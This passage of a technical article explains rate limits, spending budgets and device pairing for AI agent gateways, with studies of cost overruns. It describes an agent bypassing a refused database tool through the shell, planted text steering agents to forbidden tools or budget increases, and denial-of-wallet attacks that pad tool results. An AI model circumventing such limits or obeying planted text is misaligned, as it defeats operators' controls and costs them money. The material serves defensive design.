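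The key should also be a value the caller cannot invent. IBM's *Gateway & Tool-Level Rate Limiting* (2025) counts calls by tool and authenticated user or client. The web component in Microsoft's *Kill Switch & Rate Limiting* takes the agent's identity from a request header, so unless another component verifies that header, a program can get a full bucket by changing its name. Under Microsoft's draft specification, developers should ignore capitalization and surrounding spaces in agent names, but this only stops the most trivial changes.

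#### Separate and shared buckets

If k agents each have their own bucket, together they can make up to

k(b + rT)

calls in T seconds. Suppose Nair's company runs five agents on one database, each with b = 10 and r = 0.5. The database could receive 200 calls in a minute, although no agent exceeds 40. If an agent can start helpers with buckets of their own, it can raise its own allowance.

A single shared bucket keeps the total at 40 however many agents there are. But one agent stuck in a loop can take every permit as soon as it appears, leaving none for the other four. IBM's developers cite the risk of one client monopolising resources as a reason to limit each client separately.

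Using both kinds of bucket solves most of the problem. In Microsoft's tutorial, each agent has a bucket of 20 permits that gains 10 per second, and all agents share a bucket of 200 that gains 100 per second. A call needs a permit from both. It takes ten agents at full speed to exhaust the shared bucket, so one faulty agent cannot block the others, though a large group still could. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests putting requests from waiting users ahead of background work. This protects people from delays but may make the background agents wait even longer.

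Resetting an agent's bucket also weakens the bound on its calls. In Microsoft's toolkit, an agent gets a new, full bucket when it moves to a different privilege level. Each move can allow another burst, so an operator should restrict how often an agent can change level.

### The order of checks at the gateway

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presented the open-source toolkit to which the draft gateway specification belongs. Under the specification, a gateway checks each tool call in this order:

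1. If the tool is on the deny list, the gateway refuses the call.
2. If there is an allow list and the tool is not on it, the gateway refuses the call.
3. If the tool is on the list of sensitive tools, the gateway asks for approval. It refuses the call if the answer is no, if the decision is still pending or if nobody has set up a way to ask.
4. If the agent has used up its rate limit, the gateway refuses the call. Otherwise it uses one unit of the allowance and forwards the call.

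The deny list takes precedence when a tool is on both lists. An empty allow list permits every tool not on the deny list, which is surprisingly open for a specification otherwise intended to refuse when in doubt.

If the gateway counts calls last, after its other checks, it counts only those that go ahead. If planted text makes an agent request a forbidden tool 100 times, the gateway refuses every request without reducing the agent's allowance, so the agent can still do its proper work.

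The disadvantage is that nothing limits the number of approval requests. A looping agent could send Nair hundreds of prompts, which encourages Nair to approve them without reading them. Nair might also approve a call that the gateway then refuses because the allowance has run out, and the agent would have to ask again.

The specification contradicts itself on whether calls blocked by the deny list count against the agent's allowance. A later clause says that every call to the checking function must use one unit of the allowance, which would include blocked calls. Developers who follow different clauses could build gateways that behave differently. Under the later clause, an agent that repeatedly checks whether a pending approval has come through would use up its allowance.

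Zhu and colleagues apply the rate limit right after the gateway identifies the caller and checks its network address, and before it checks permissions and policy. A request over the limit must not create a draft for a person to review, so a looping agent cannot send reviewers drafts faster than the limit allows. Microsoft's *MCP Governance Policies* describes another proxy in the same toolkit that also applies its general rate limit before the policy rules.

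The right order depends on whether the limit is meant for attempts or completed actions. A gateway could set a generous limit on all attempts at the start, a strict limit on approval requests just before the prompt, and a separate limit on the calls it forwards. This requires two more counters and avoids both problems.

### When the counter fails or there are several

When a limiter cannot read its counter, it can either refuse the call (fail closed) or let it through (fail open). Microsoft's draft requires it to refuse. Guan argues that it should let the call through because losing a few counts is better than dropping all legitimate traffic.

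Guan's argument concerns ordinary web services, where an extra request usually does little harm. It is less convincing for an agent that can delete customer records. But failing closed also has risks. An agent that stops halfway may cancel an order without paying the refund, and anyone who can overload the counter can halt every agent. A sensible compromise is to refuse changes while the counter is down and let reads continue under a small temporary limit.

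Failing closed also depends on the gateway detecting the fault. Guan describes a database cluster in which the main machine confirms a new call count, then crashes before copying it to a backup. The backup takes over with the old, lower count. Because the gateway gets no error, it keeps using that count and admits too many calls.

It is simplest to keep the counter in the gateway program's memory, but a restart then erases it, and each running copy of the gateway has its own. Agentgateway's local limits work this way. With n copies, the bound for one agent becomes n(b + rT), so three copies raise a limit of 40 calls a minute to 120. The July revision of MCP makes it more likely that one agent's calls will be spread across copies. Servers that used sessions often needed all of a client's requests to reach the same machine, but Kearns (2026) explains in *MCP in production* that any copy can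 now answer any request.

A shared store gives all copies one count, but two copies may update it at once. In Guan's example, both read 31, add one and write 32, when the count should be 33. To prevent this, the store has to check and update the count as one indivisible step. In Microsoft's code library *agentmesh-mcp 3.2.1*, the interface for such stores combines the check and the update in a single operation. A developer who connects an outside database still has to make sure the database performs that operation without interruption.

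### Limits by operation in MCP

Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each tenant (a customer organisation that shares a service) to ten `execute_sql` calls per minute. Previously, a gateway had to open every message to find the tool's name and the tenant. Agentgateway can still read messages this way, and its documentation shows limits of three calls a minute for two expensive tools and ten a minute for each of the others.

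Under the July revision, the gateway can read the tool's name from the `Mcp-Name` header. A server can also mark a parameter, such as the tenant, and the client must then copy its value into a header whose name starts with `Mcp-Param-`. The gateway keeps one counter for each combination of the two headers' values.

A dishonest client could name a harmless tool in the header and `execute_sql` in the message. Model Context Protocol's *HTTP Header Standardization for Streamable HTTP Transport* (2026) therefore requires any server that processes the message to reject it if the two differ. Earlier versions of MCP don't have this rule, so a gateway that relies on these headers should also check the protocol version and either refuse older traffic or send it to a component that reads the whole message.

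The values in the header and message can match and still be false. An agent could name another tenant in both places, and the gateway would count the call against that tenant's allowance, possibly using it up. The standard warns against trusting such values and requires a separate check against the user's permissions before access. For rate limits, it is safer to determine the tenant from the credential.

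The header also identifies the tool but not what the call does, so it is the same whether an `execute_sql` call reads one row or empties a table. If the server's developers offer separate tools for reading and deleting, the gateway can give each its own limit.

Counting calls by tool can also reveal a fault that is hard to see in the total. Kearns cites a GitHub workflow that only had to scan local files, but in one run the agent called a repository search tool 342 times. Those calls were unnecessary and made up 58% of the total. A low limit on that tool would have drawn attention to the problem early, while an overall limit would mostly have slowed the useful calls too.

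### What an agent does after a refusal

A web service normally refuses an excess call with status code 429, "Too Many Requests", and can add a Retry-After header with the wait time. For a bucket, the wait is the time until the next permit, which is at most two seconds when r = 0.5. Under Microsoft's sliding window, an agent that used its 100 calls at once would wait nearly 300 seconds.

If several agents receive the same delay, they may all retry at once and exceed the limit again. Zhu and colleagues say that clients given no delay should wait longer after each refusal and vary the wait at random. Warning agents before they reach the limit also helps. Microsoft's limiter can signal that an agent has used 80% of its bucket, and *HiveMind* (2026) describes a proxy that reads a provider's rate-limit headers and pauses agents when little capacity remains. In *Rethinking HTTP API Rate Limiting*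 (2025), each client adjusts its own bucket, slowing down after failures and speeding up after successes. These measures prevent needless refusals, but they depend on the client's cooperation, so they cannot replace a limit at the gateway.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* advises clients to pass tool errors to the model so that it can correct the parameters and try again. This helps when a date is badly written, but when a rate limit refuses a valid request, the only remedy is to wait. The model may rewrite the query anyway, or look for another way to get the same data. If Nair's database agent could also run shell commands, it might respond to a refusal of `run_sql` by starting a database program from the shell. Those queries would bypass a limit on `run_sql` but would still count towards a limit enforced at the database on the agent's credential.

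Unclear messages make this more likely. In agentgateway's sample output, the same rate limit produces two different errors. One begins with a failure to call the tool and the other with a failure to connect to the server, and both mention the rate limit only at the end. A model could easily conclude that the server was broken and try something else. A better design would have the agent's software wait and repeat the call without asking the model for a new plan.

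Zhu and colleagues give each kind of refusal a fixed code and a matching response. After a rate-limit refusal, the client waits. After a policy refusal, it informs the operator and does not retry blindly. If automatic execution is switched off, it accepts a draft for a person to approve. A program can follow these rules without interpreting an error message. Models that see the codes directly may not obey the rules, but the paper's design does not rely on them to do so because the server enforces every rule.

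Retries can themselves cause damage. If a payment succeeds but the reply gets lost, an agent that tries again may pay twice. Zhu and colleagues address this with an idempotency key, a label that stays the same across all attempts at one action. When the server receives a label it has already processed, it returns the earlier result instead of repeating the payment.

A limiter may also count refused attempts. Guan describes a design in which a client that keeps retrying gets nothing through until it stops, although the accompanying pseudocode records only accepted requests. Counting refusals discourages constant retrying, but it could lock out a badly written agent for hours. It seems better to record refusals in the audit log without counting them toward the limit, because a long series of refusals is a sign of trouble.

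### Limits on login and pairing attempts

A limit on attempts to log in, or to pair a new device with the gateway, should make it infeasible for a caller whose identity is not yet known to guess a secret, rather than keep useful work at a reasonable pace.

Suppose a new device has to supply a six-digit code that is valid for ten minutes. A limit of 240 attempts a minute, reasonable for tool calls, would allow an attacker 2,400 guesses at a million possible codes, or a 0.24% chance of success. A bucket that starts with five attempts and gains one a minute would allow 15 guesses, or a 0.0015% chance. With a four-digit code, the limit of 240 a minute would give the attacker a 24% chance.

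The gateway has to count these attempts before it has authenticated the caller, so it cannot use the caller's identity as the key. It needs to count by both network address and account, because an attacker with many addresses can get around an address-only limit, and a stranger can trigger an account-only limit to lock out the owner. The limits must also cover every route, since an exemption led to a password-guessing flaw in OpenClaw.

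### The objection that one call is enough

The main objection to rate limits is that the worst action may take only one call. Nair's database agent deleted 1,842 rows with one command, and a limit on calls would probably not have prevented the Replit deletion either. A bucket must hold at least one permit to allow any work, and the agent can use that permit for a destructive call.

#### Charging by severity

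One response is to require more permits for dangerous calls. Microsoft's limiter accepts a permit count for each call, with a default of one. If a deletion requires ten permits and the bucket holds ten, an agent can delete something only when the bucket is full, and with r = 0.5 it must then wait 20 seconds before the next deletion. This spaces deletions out but still allows the first. Requiring 11 permits would block every deletion, because the bucket can't hold that many.

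Weights work better when they measure a call's effect. If deleting each row used one permit and the bucket held 100, the gateway would refuse to delete 1,842 rows but allow an agent to remove three. The gateway would have to know the number of rows in advance. Zhu and colleagues specify a step for this, called preflight, in which the server works out the impact of a proposed change before running it. The server also hashes the command and its impact, and refuses to run the final request automatically if it does not match the hash. However, somebody has to write a reliable impact calculation for each tool, and an estimate that is too low could let a large deletion through.

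#### Separate limits for changes

An operator can also give reads and writes separate buckets, so an agent can look up hundreds of records but change only a few. This limits repeated damage without slowing ordinary research, but the first harmful change still goes through.

Microsoft's sample policy goes further for databases. It allows ten queries a minute and refuses any that contain the words DROP, DELETE, TRUNCATE or ALTER. The ban on those words, rather than the rate limit, would have stopped Nair's agent. But an UPDATE command containing none of the four words can still overwrite every row with blanks. A database account with read-only permission is a firmer barrier for agents that never need to change anything.

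#### Delay before an irreversible action

A waiting period can help even with a single call. Under Zhu and colleagues' protocol, a request to change something normally creates a draft, which runs only once a person approves it or an explicit, time-limited rule allows it to run automatically. A draft showing 1,842 rows on the production server would have given Nair a much better chance of noticing the mistake than the vague prompt did. Zhu and colleagues tested how their software handles requests, not how often reviewers catch errors, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

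The data may change while a draft waits. A customer who was inactive at 2:00 may place an order at 2:30, and the approved deletion would then remove an active customer. An optional check in the protocol records the state of the data when the draft is made and blocks the action if the data has since changed.

Delaying an action is useful only if somebody receives an alert and can cancel it in time. Delay can do harm when the action is protective, such as blocking a stolen credential. An operator should therefore delay deletions, payments and messages to outsiders, but let agents revoke access immediately.

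#### Time for detection

An ordinary limit is most useful against harm that takes many calls. If a company needs D seconds to notice a problem and stop the agent, the agent can make at most b + rD calls in the meantime. With b = 10, r = 0.5 and D = 300 (five minutes), that is 160 calls, while an unlimited agent making ten calls a second could make 3,000.

Suppose a hijacked agent tries to copy 50,000 customer records, one per call. Under the same limit this takes almost 28 hours, so the company has a good chance of noticing. But if each call can return 1,000 records, the agent needs only 50 calls and finishes in 80 seconds. The limit on calls then gives almost no protection unless the size of each result is also limited. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway that separately limits the number of tool calls, their duration and the amount of data they carry.

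The time gained by a rate limit must also be used to act. Microsoft's toolkit lists repeated rate-limit breaches as one reason to shut an agent down. Its shutdown procedure tries to reverse any steps still in progress, but it cannot recall a sent email or a copied record. An agent that stays just below the limit would not trigger this shutdown condition, and because the maximum number of calls, b + rT, grows with time, it could do a great deal of harm over a week. Stopping such an agent requires a cap on the total number of calls as well as on their rate.

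## How budgets stop runaway loops and spending

A budget for the whole task matters most when an agent works slowly, makes no progress and never stops.

### Why a slow loop becomes expensive

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the whole conversation normally goes back to it every time, including all the earlier tool results. The provider charges for reading it again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. If the first prompt has P tokens and each tool result adds T, then N calls send

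N·P + T·N(N−1)/2

input tokens. With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, ten calls send 65,000 tokens and 100 calls send 5.15 million, which is 79 times as many. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the bill rises from about 20 cents to $15.45. Many providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers these amounts, but each call still costs more than the one before.

Suppose the agent's software trims the history once it reaches 100,000 tokens, so each call costs 30 cents from then on. An agent that repeats a failing step every 30 seconds makes two calls a minute, so a limit of 30 calls a minute never blocks it. If no one stops it over a 60-hour weekend, it makes 7,200 calls, which cost about $2,100.

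*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects public reports of agents that overspent. One user of Claude Code spent $235 in four days because of a fault in how the program condensed its history. A user of another agent program reported about $2,150 in unintended charges.

The budget has to apply to the individual task. Many companies already have a monthly cap on their account with the model provider, but a cap of $5,000 would let the weekend loop spend its $2,100. If the loop did reach the cap, every other agent on the account would stop too.

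### What an operator can cap

| Control | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on calls or steps | Long loops | A few very large calls |
| Cap on tokens | Long conversations and oversized tool results | Fees for paid tools; a switch to a dearer model |
| Cap on working time | Tools that hang, tasks that drag on | Fast, expensive work |
| Cap on money | Total cost, whichever models the agent uses | Charges the budget system cannot price |
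| Loop detector | Repeated calls without progress | Loops in which the agent varies each call |

A step cap is a poor substitute for a spending cap. In one incident in Khan's collection, a single call contained up to two million tokens. Khan also ran a retry loop under the step limits of three popular agent frameworks, with a spending target of about half a cent, and the overshoot reached 1,395% of that target. LiteLLM, a widely used gateway for model calls, offers both kinds of cap for each session, according to its *Agent Iteration Budgets* documentation.

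Time caps need a clear rule for which time counts. Docker counts only the time its agents spend working, because otherwise a two-minute budget could run out while the user was reading an answer.

A spending cap counts only the charges on its price list. Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a cap that covers model tokens, web searches and running time at public list prices. The cap doesn't count fees that an outside service charges for a tool call, so an agent that orders paid credit reports could run up a large bill without reaching it.

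The period a budget covers matters as much as its amount. In Docker's software, each new session starts with a fresh budget. Anthropic applies a scheduled agent's budget separately to each session, so an agent that runs every hour with a $20 cap could spend $480 a day. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate limits for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes how an operator can put several limits on one credential, such as $10 a day and $100 a month.

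A loop detector can act long before a cap does. The detector in TokenOps, Microsoft's open-source system for controlling the cost of agent runs, looks for repeated actions that return the same result. It first adds a correction to the conversation and halts the run only if the repetition continues. The gateway in *Bounded Autonomy* also checks whether the business data has changed, which helps catch an agent that keeps rewording the same useless query. Detectors can miss real loops or flag legitimate repetition. An agent waiting for a software build to finish may have good reason to make the same status check 20 times and get the same answer, so the operator has to exempt such calls or set a higher threshold.

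### Reserving the cost before the call

The cost of a model call is unknown until the model finishes writing. A system with a strict budget therefore reserves money before the call, as a hotel places a hold on a guest's card. Let B be the cap, S the amount already spent, R the amount reserved for calls still running, and e the estimate for the next call.

1. The budget system estimates the most the call could cost. It counts the input tokens, adds the maximum output the call allows, and multiplies by the prices.
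2. If S + R + e is greater than B, it refuses the call.
3. Otherwise it adds e to R, and the call runs.
4. When the result arrives, the system settles. It removes e from R and adds the actual cost c to S.

Total spending stays within the cap B as long as each actual cost c is no greater than its estimate e, because S + R never exceeds B at step 3 and settlement then cannot raise it.

The reserved amount matters when several agents share a budget. Suppose 100 units are left and two sub-agents each want to make a call that costs 80. Without reservation, both see 100 units left, make their calls, and together spend 160. With reservation, the first sub-agent's call puts 80 units in R. The check for the second call then gives 0 + 80 + 80 = 160, which is more than 100, so the system refuses it. If the first call turns out to cost only 15, the second sub-agent can try again, because 15 + 0 + 80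 = 95.

As with a shared call counter, the check and the reservation have to happen as one indivisible step, or both sub-agents could still pass.

All the agents also have to use the same ledger. Microsoft's developers found this when testing TokenOps with a research agent that passed its findings to a summarising agent. The run had a budget of $2, but each agent's process kept its own count starting at zero, so together they could spend $4. Every test had passed despite this flaw, which the developers fixed by moving the count into a shared ledger. By default, however, TokenOps still checks a local copy before each call and updates the shared figure just after it, which avoids a network round trip. This seems to leave a short period in which two agents can both pass the check, so an operator who needs a firm cap should choose the stricter setting, which reads the shared ledger every time.

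If the network fails or the program crashes, the result of a call may never arrive, but the provider may still charge for it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a runtime for long-lived agents, charges the full reservation unless a better measurement exists, and returns the reservation only if the call certainly never started. *Bounded Autonomy* keeps the reservation open until the gateway has established the cost. Releasing it immediately would be riskier, because an agent could keep retrying a call that timed out without any of the attempts counting against the budget.

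### When the gateway learns the cost afterwards

Many products don't reserve budget before a call and instead add up costs after each one. LiteLLM checks the spending already recorded in its database and refuses requests once a credential has exceeded its budget. Anthropic checks spending between model requests, so a session with a cap of 50 cents may stop at 53.

Khan tested five such arrangements and a reserving budget on a retry loop with a two-cent cap. The five were three step limits in agent frameworks, a cost-tracking add-on, and LiteLLM's proxy. All five exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, and the reserving budget never did. The runs used a setting that makes the model's answers nearly identical, so the 30 repetitions amount to little more than one observation for each arrangement. Khan's better evidence comes from 160 runs with varied answers, in which the reserving budget never exceeded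 the cap or refused a call that would have fit within it.

The overshoot matters less when the budget is larger. One extra call is a large share of a two-cent budget, but for a single agent with a $20 budget, an extra 30-cent call is 1.5% of the total. The overshoot grows with the number of agents working at once. Anthropic says it is at most one request per thread, so 50 parallel threads making 30-cent requests could exceed the budget by $15.

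A missing spending record is a more serious problem than a delayed one. If an operator runs LiteLLM without a database, it has no spending total to compare with its overall budget. It logs one warning at startup, then serves requests past the limit. An operator can test whether the limit works by setting a one-cent budget and checking that the gateway refuses the second or third request.

### The catalogue of 63 overruns

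Khan's collection contains 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 across 21 agent frameworks and related projects. Khan started with GitHub projects that had at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and kept those that offered a budget setting or had a problem report about excessive cost. Searches for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway" produced 167 candidate reports, of which 110 met the criteria. Those 110 were the 63 incidents, 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged a missing or broken control, 14 requests for new budget features and five borderline cases.

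Khan also sorted all 110 by cause:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | 27 |
| Cost that the user could not see | 22 |
| Growing conversation history | 13 |
| Growing stored data | 13 |
| No budget control available | 12 |
| Work passed to sub-agents | 11 |
| Provider settings silently ignored | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

A second person classified the reports independently. Agreement was high on whether a report was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Agreement on the causes was moderate, at 0.44, so the table gives a rough picture. The kappa of 0.84 does not directly support the number 63, because Khan divided the reports into incidents and other cases by a separate editorial judgement.

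The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are. Khan selected projects partly because they had such problems, and there is no count of the runs that went well. The catalogue also excludes closed products such as Cursor and ChatGPT, and companies that dealt with their bills privately. To reduce the selection problem, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without budget keywords and found relevant reports in 12. This makes it less likely that only a few badly written programs have the problem, but the result is a share of projects, not of agents or tasks.

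Khan remarks that nobody prevented any of the overruns before a user had paid for them. A search for overruns is unlikely to find those that somebody prevented, so this is weak evidence of how well existing controls work. Developers fixed several of the bugs within two days of a report, which suggests that the missing checks were often simple.

### The delegation test

Eleven of the 110 reports involved sub-agents. Khan ran a small test of that failure by starting three sub-agents at the same time under one cap. Each call was estimated beforehand at 31 units and cost 23, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent.

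| Budget | Cap | Calls that ran | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Typed budget, split three ways | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Typed budget, split three ways | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The lock lets only one sub-agent at a time check the counter and reserve part of the budget. The typed budget is a program component in Rust, a language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Once the main agent has handed part of its budget to a sub-agent, the compiler rejects any code that tries to spend the same money again. A programmer who forgets a lock may not notice until the bill arrives, whereas the compiler catches a copied budget before the program can run.

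Both methods kept every run within the cap, so the type helps guard against programmer mistakes but doesn't tighten the limit. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimates worked equally well. The typed budget also works only within one Rust program, and Khan found that none of the frameworks in the catalogue were written in Rust.

Staying within the cap reduced the amount of work done. Two calls would have cost 46 units, within the cap of 60, but their estimates came to 62, so the locked counter allowed only one. The three-way split gave each sub-agent 20 units, less than the estimate for a single call, so no calls ran. A shared pool with a lock is usually better for a small budget, because unused money stays available to whichever agent needs it.

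### Estimates that are too high or too low

Khan's default method estimates tokens from the length of the text and, for Anthropic's models, doubles the result as a safety margin. It typically reserves four to six times what a call costs. The surplus returns to the budget after each call, so it affects a single agent only near the end of its budget. In a trial with a Rust agent framework, a five-cent budget covered 22 of 40 tasks, and the system refused the rest with almost a cent unspent. When many agents work in parallel, their reservations add up, and the system may refuse calls while most of the money is unspent.

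An estimator that adjusts to recent calls lowered the typical reservation to about twice the call's actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens was nearly exact but added roughly one to two seconds to every call. For an agent that makes hundreds of short calls, the estimator is probably the best compromise.

Models that reason before answering are an exception to the guarantee. Providers bill for reasoning tokens that do not appear in the answer, which Khan puts at five to 50 times the visible text. According to Khan, the usual output limit does not cover these tokens, so the actual cost can exceed the reservation. Operators can prevent this by setting the provider's own limit on reasoning and reserving for that amount as well. Ordinary reservation works if the output limit does include hidden tokens, so operators should check the provider's current rules.

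Settlement also relies on the provider's report of what each call used. Khan simulated a provider that reported only a fifth of the true usage. All 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap, by 138% on average. Comparing the ledger with the real bill after every three calls reduced the average overrun to 23%. Deliberate under-reporting is unlikely, but the catalogue contains four reports of missing or wrong usage figures. A program that cancels an answer midway may also never receive the final count.

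### Attacks on the bill

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an attacker makes a victim's system use services that the victim has to pay for. Zhang and colleagues studied a version in which the attacker controls the results of a tool that the operator has already approved. The tool returns plausible answers with extra text and a suggestion to fetch more. The agent stores the extra text and sends it again with every later call at the victim's expense, so the attacker needs neither the victim's password nor access to the victim's computer.

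In a small controlled test, adding 400 tokens of padding to the first of three tool results made each later call about 400 tokens longer, although the later results were clean. With padding in every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. When the agent's software removed the padding before the next call, the excess disappeared and the agent still completed its task.

The larger experiment covered 243 runs with six families of models. Among the 69 attack sessions with a known price, the most expensive cost $3.40, while no normal session cost more than 2.5 cents. One session processed 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call, but this ratio is also high for long, harmless tasks because it compares a whole session with its own opening prompt. The main danger is that an attack keeps the agent running. When attacks and normal sessions both lasted four turns, the two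 most effective attacks cost 19 to 31% more than normal sessions, and a third cost about the same or even less.

Zhang and colleagues propose four rules that the agent's software applies before each new model call. The table gives the rules' moderate settings and the legitimate work each rule stopped in separate tests.

| Rule | Moderate setting | Legitimate runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per turn, 50,000 per session | 0 of 1,050, for a plain 20,000-token ceiling |
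| Growth | More than 10,000 new tokens in a turn, or more than 2,000 if that is over three times the first prompt | 2 of 1,050 |
| Tool use | 5 turns in a row with tool calls, 3 calls per turn, 15 in total | 60 of 60 long workflows |
| Cost | $0.10 | 9 of 24 workflows |

Together the rules stopped all 41 recorded attacks in a replay, and the growth rule usually acted first. Recorded attacks are fixed and can't adapt to the defence, so the researchers also built attacks that stayed just below the growth threshold. The other rules stopped those at a cost of at most 10.5 cents per attack. In live tests the rules stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and a provider's limit on message size stopped the other two.

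The right-hand column shows that a fixed cap can easily interrupt legitimate work. The limit on consecutive tool turns ended every workflow of eight to 12 steps at the sixth turn. After the researchers changed the rule to act only when the history was also growing abnormally, it interrupted none of them, though the cost cap still stopped seven. In the test of the cost cap alone, all nine interrupted workflows had finished nine of their ten steps. With a budget that released up to 16 cents as the agent made verified progress, the agent completed 22 of 24 tasks, compared with 13 under the fixed cap. Some of that gain must come from the extra six cents, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of tying the budget to progress.

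These settings would be far too tight for many real agents, since opening one long document can add more than 10,000 tokens. An operator should adopt the kinds of rules used in this work but set the limits based on records of normal tasks.

Shortening the history reduces spending directly. In the same study, keeping every raw tool result cost 21 to 36% more than deleting or summarising old ones. When tasks needed earlier results, agents that deleted them succeeded on only two of 12 tasks with each of two providers, while agents that summarised them succeeded on ten with one provider and 11 with the other. Fixed rules produced the summaries, so no extra model call was needed.

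### A budget for each step

*Bounded Autonomy* divides a task into steps before it starts and gives each step its own token budget, based on records of normal runs. The next step opens only after the controlling software has checked the business data and confirmed that the previous step is complete. An agent cannot get more tokens by retrying, restarting or using another name. If a step uses up its budget, the agent may draw on a recovery pool shared across the whole task. The pool's size is fixed at the start, and nothing refills it.

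The researchers tested this on simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing an airline booking, and compared it with an agent that had the same list of steps but no budgets. The figures are for the strongest version of each attack and one of the two models.

| Attack | Tokens per task without budgets | Reduction with budgets | Task success without and with budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in several tool results | 274,700 | 22.5% | 57% and 43% |
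| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | 76.9% | 3 points lower with budgets |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 5.1% | 43% and 48% |

Without an attack, adding budgets had little effect. One model's success rate stayed at 76%, the other's rose from 83% to 86%, and total token use changed by less than 2%.

The defence saved the most, 76.9%, against oversized tool results, which are also the easiest attack to stop. A simple size limit might have achieved much of that saving, but the experiment did not test one. Against repeated padding, the defence saved 22.5%, but the success rate fell from 57% to 43%, so the budget would have helped an attacker who wanted to disrupt the service rather than inflate the bill. The method also needs someone to define the steps in advance and software to verify each one, which is realistic for refunds and bookings but much harder for open-ended research or programming.

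### What happens at the cap

An agent that reaches its cap can stop for good, pause until a person decides, or finish with what it has. Docker stops the run when it crosses any limit. Anthropic pauses the session, preserves its history and working files, and resumes the work automatically when somebody raises or removes the budget.

To keep spending below the cap, TokenOps switches to a cheaper model at about 80% of the budget and tells the agent to answer from what it already has. If spending still reaches the limit, it refuses further calls until an operator resumes the run. In 27 trials, Microsoft's developers measured an average cost of 1.4 cents per run, against 6.8 cents without any control. The share of runs that finished within the cap rose from 67% to 96%. That measure counts a run that exceeds the cap as a failure even if its answer is good, and Microsoft acknowledges that a cost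 control cannot check whether an answer is right. AWS suggests slowing agents down as a daily budget runs low and reserving hard cutoffs for individual runaway sessions.

The recovery results in *Bounded Autonomy* are the best evidence against simply stopping an agent. Agents under attack completed 55 to 64% of their tasks with the recovery pool, but only 21 to 31% with it switched off. A modest reserve for a second attempt can therefore help more than a slightly higher initial cap.

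#### Stopping halfway through a change

Unlike an unfinished summary, an unfinished change can be worse than none. Suppose the database agent at Priya Nair's company has to archive 1,842 old customer records by copying each one and then deleting the original. If the budget runs out after 900, the records are split between the database and the archive, and one may have been copied but not yet deleted. Running the task again from the beginning could create 900 empty or duplicate entries.

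Under Anthropic's rules, a session that has reached its cap still accepts the results of tools already running and a person's answers to pending confirmations, but it rejects anything that would start new work. An operator therefore learns how the last action ended, but the agent cannot act on the result, even to repair a failed copy, until somebody raises the budget.

Resuming is also risky because an interrupted action may or may not have taken effect. Zhang's *Agent libOS* records each action before it starts. If the record shows that the action was never sent, the system can safely release it. If the action may have begun, the system marks the outcome as unknown and does not repeat it automatically. Returning the agent to an earlier saved state does not undo changes to the outside database. *Bounded Autonomy* likewise requires checking the actual business data before a retry.

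For a change like Nair's, the operator can avoid most of the trouble by putting the copy and the deletion in one database transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. Where that is impossible, as with a payment followed by an email, the budget system should reserve enough for the whole sequence before the first action, including the cost of undoing it, and check the cap only between sequences. This makes the cap slightly less exact, but that is better than leaving a customer who has paid without a confirmation.

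Somebody also has to be available to respond when an agent pauses. If an agent reaches its cap at two in the morning, a half-changed database may stay that way until nine. The alert should include the completed work, the unfinished work and an estimate of further spending, so that the person on duty can choose between raising the budget and reversing the change. The agent must not have permission to raise its own budget, because planted text could then cause it to do so.

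## How a new device is approved

Rate limits and budgets apply equally to orders from the owner and from a thief, so the gateway must also control which phones and computers may give the agent orders and which may run commands for it. OpenAI brought control of its coding agent, Codex, to the ChatGPT mobile app in May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI brings codex to your phone* (2026). OpenAI's *Remote connections* explains that a connected phone can start tasks, approve commands and work with the files and credentials of the computer where Codex runs. A stranger with a connected phone could approve actions that a trusted person was supposed to check.

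### Why a shared password is not enough

OpenClaw's gateway is a single long-running program on a computer that the user controls. Devices connect to it in two roles. Control devices, such as a phone app, a web page or a command-line program, send instructions and change settings. (OpenClaw calls this role "operator", which here means a device, not the organisation that runs the agent.) Nodes give the agent access to things such as a camera, the device's location or a shell for running commands. One phone can have both roles.

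A gateway can have one password for all its devices. According to OpenClaw's *Operator scopes*, the gateway treats anyone who presents this password as trusted, and on several web interfaces it grants the full default permissions even if the caller asks for fewer. Suppose Priya Nair's company put the same password on six phones. The company could not tell from the password which phone had sent an order. If someone lost a phone, the company would have to change the password on the other five. A phone that only needed to display progress could also start deletions. OSV's *OpenClaw unpaired device identity can bypass operator pairing and self-assign operator scopes* records a flaw in some February 2026 versions that let anyone with the shared credential claim administrator rights for an unapproved device.

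Nodes also need their own identity because the agent sends them work and relies on their replies. If a stranger's laptop could impersonate the staging server, it would receive the agent's commands, including any passwords in them, and could return false results or planted instructions. Since version 2026.3.31, OpenClaw has also restricted the tools available to work that a node starts.

### From a new key to a working node

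Suppose Nair wants the agent to run commands on a build server, a machine that assembles software. OpenClaw's *Node pairing* and *Gateway protocol auth* describe the manual procedure for approving a new device.

1. The server has a secret key and a matching public key. Its device ID comes from a fingerprint of the public key, so another machine cannot use that ID without the secret key.
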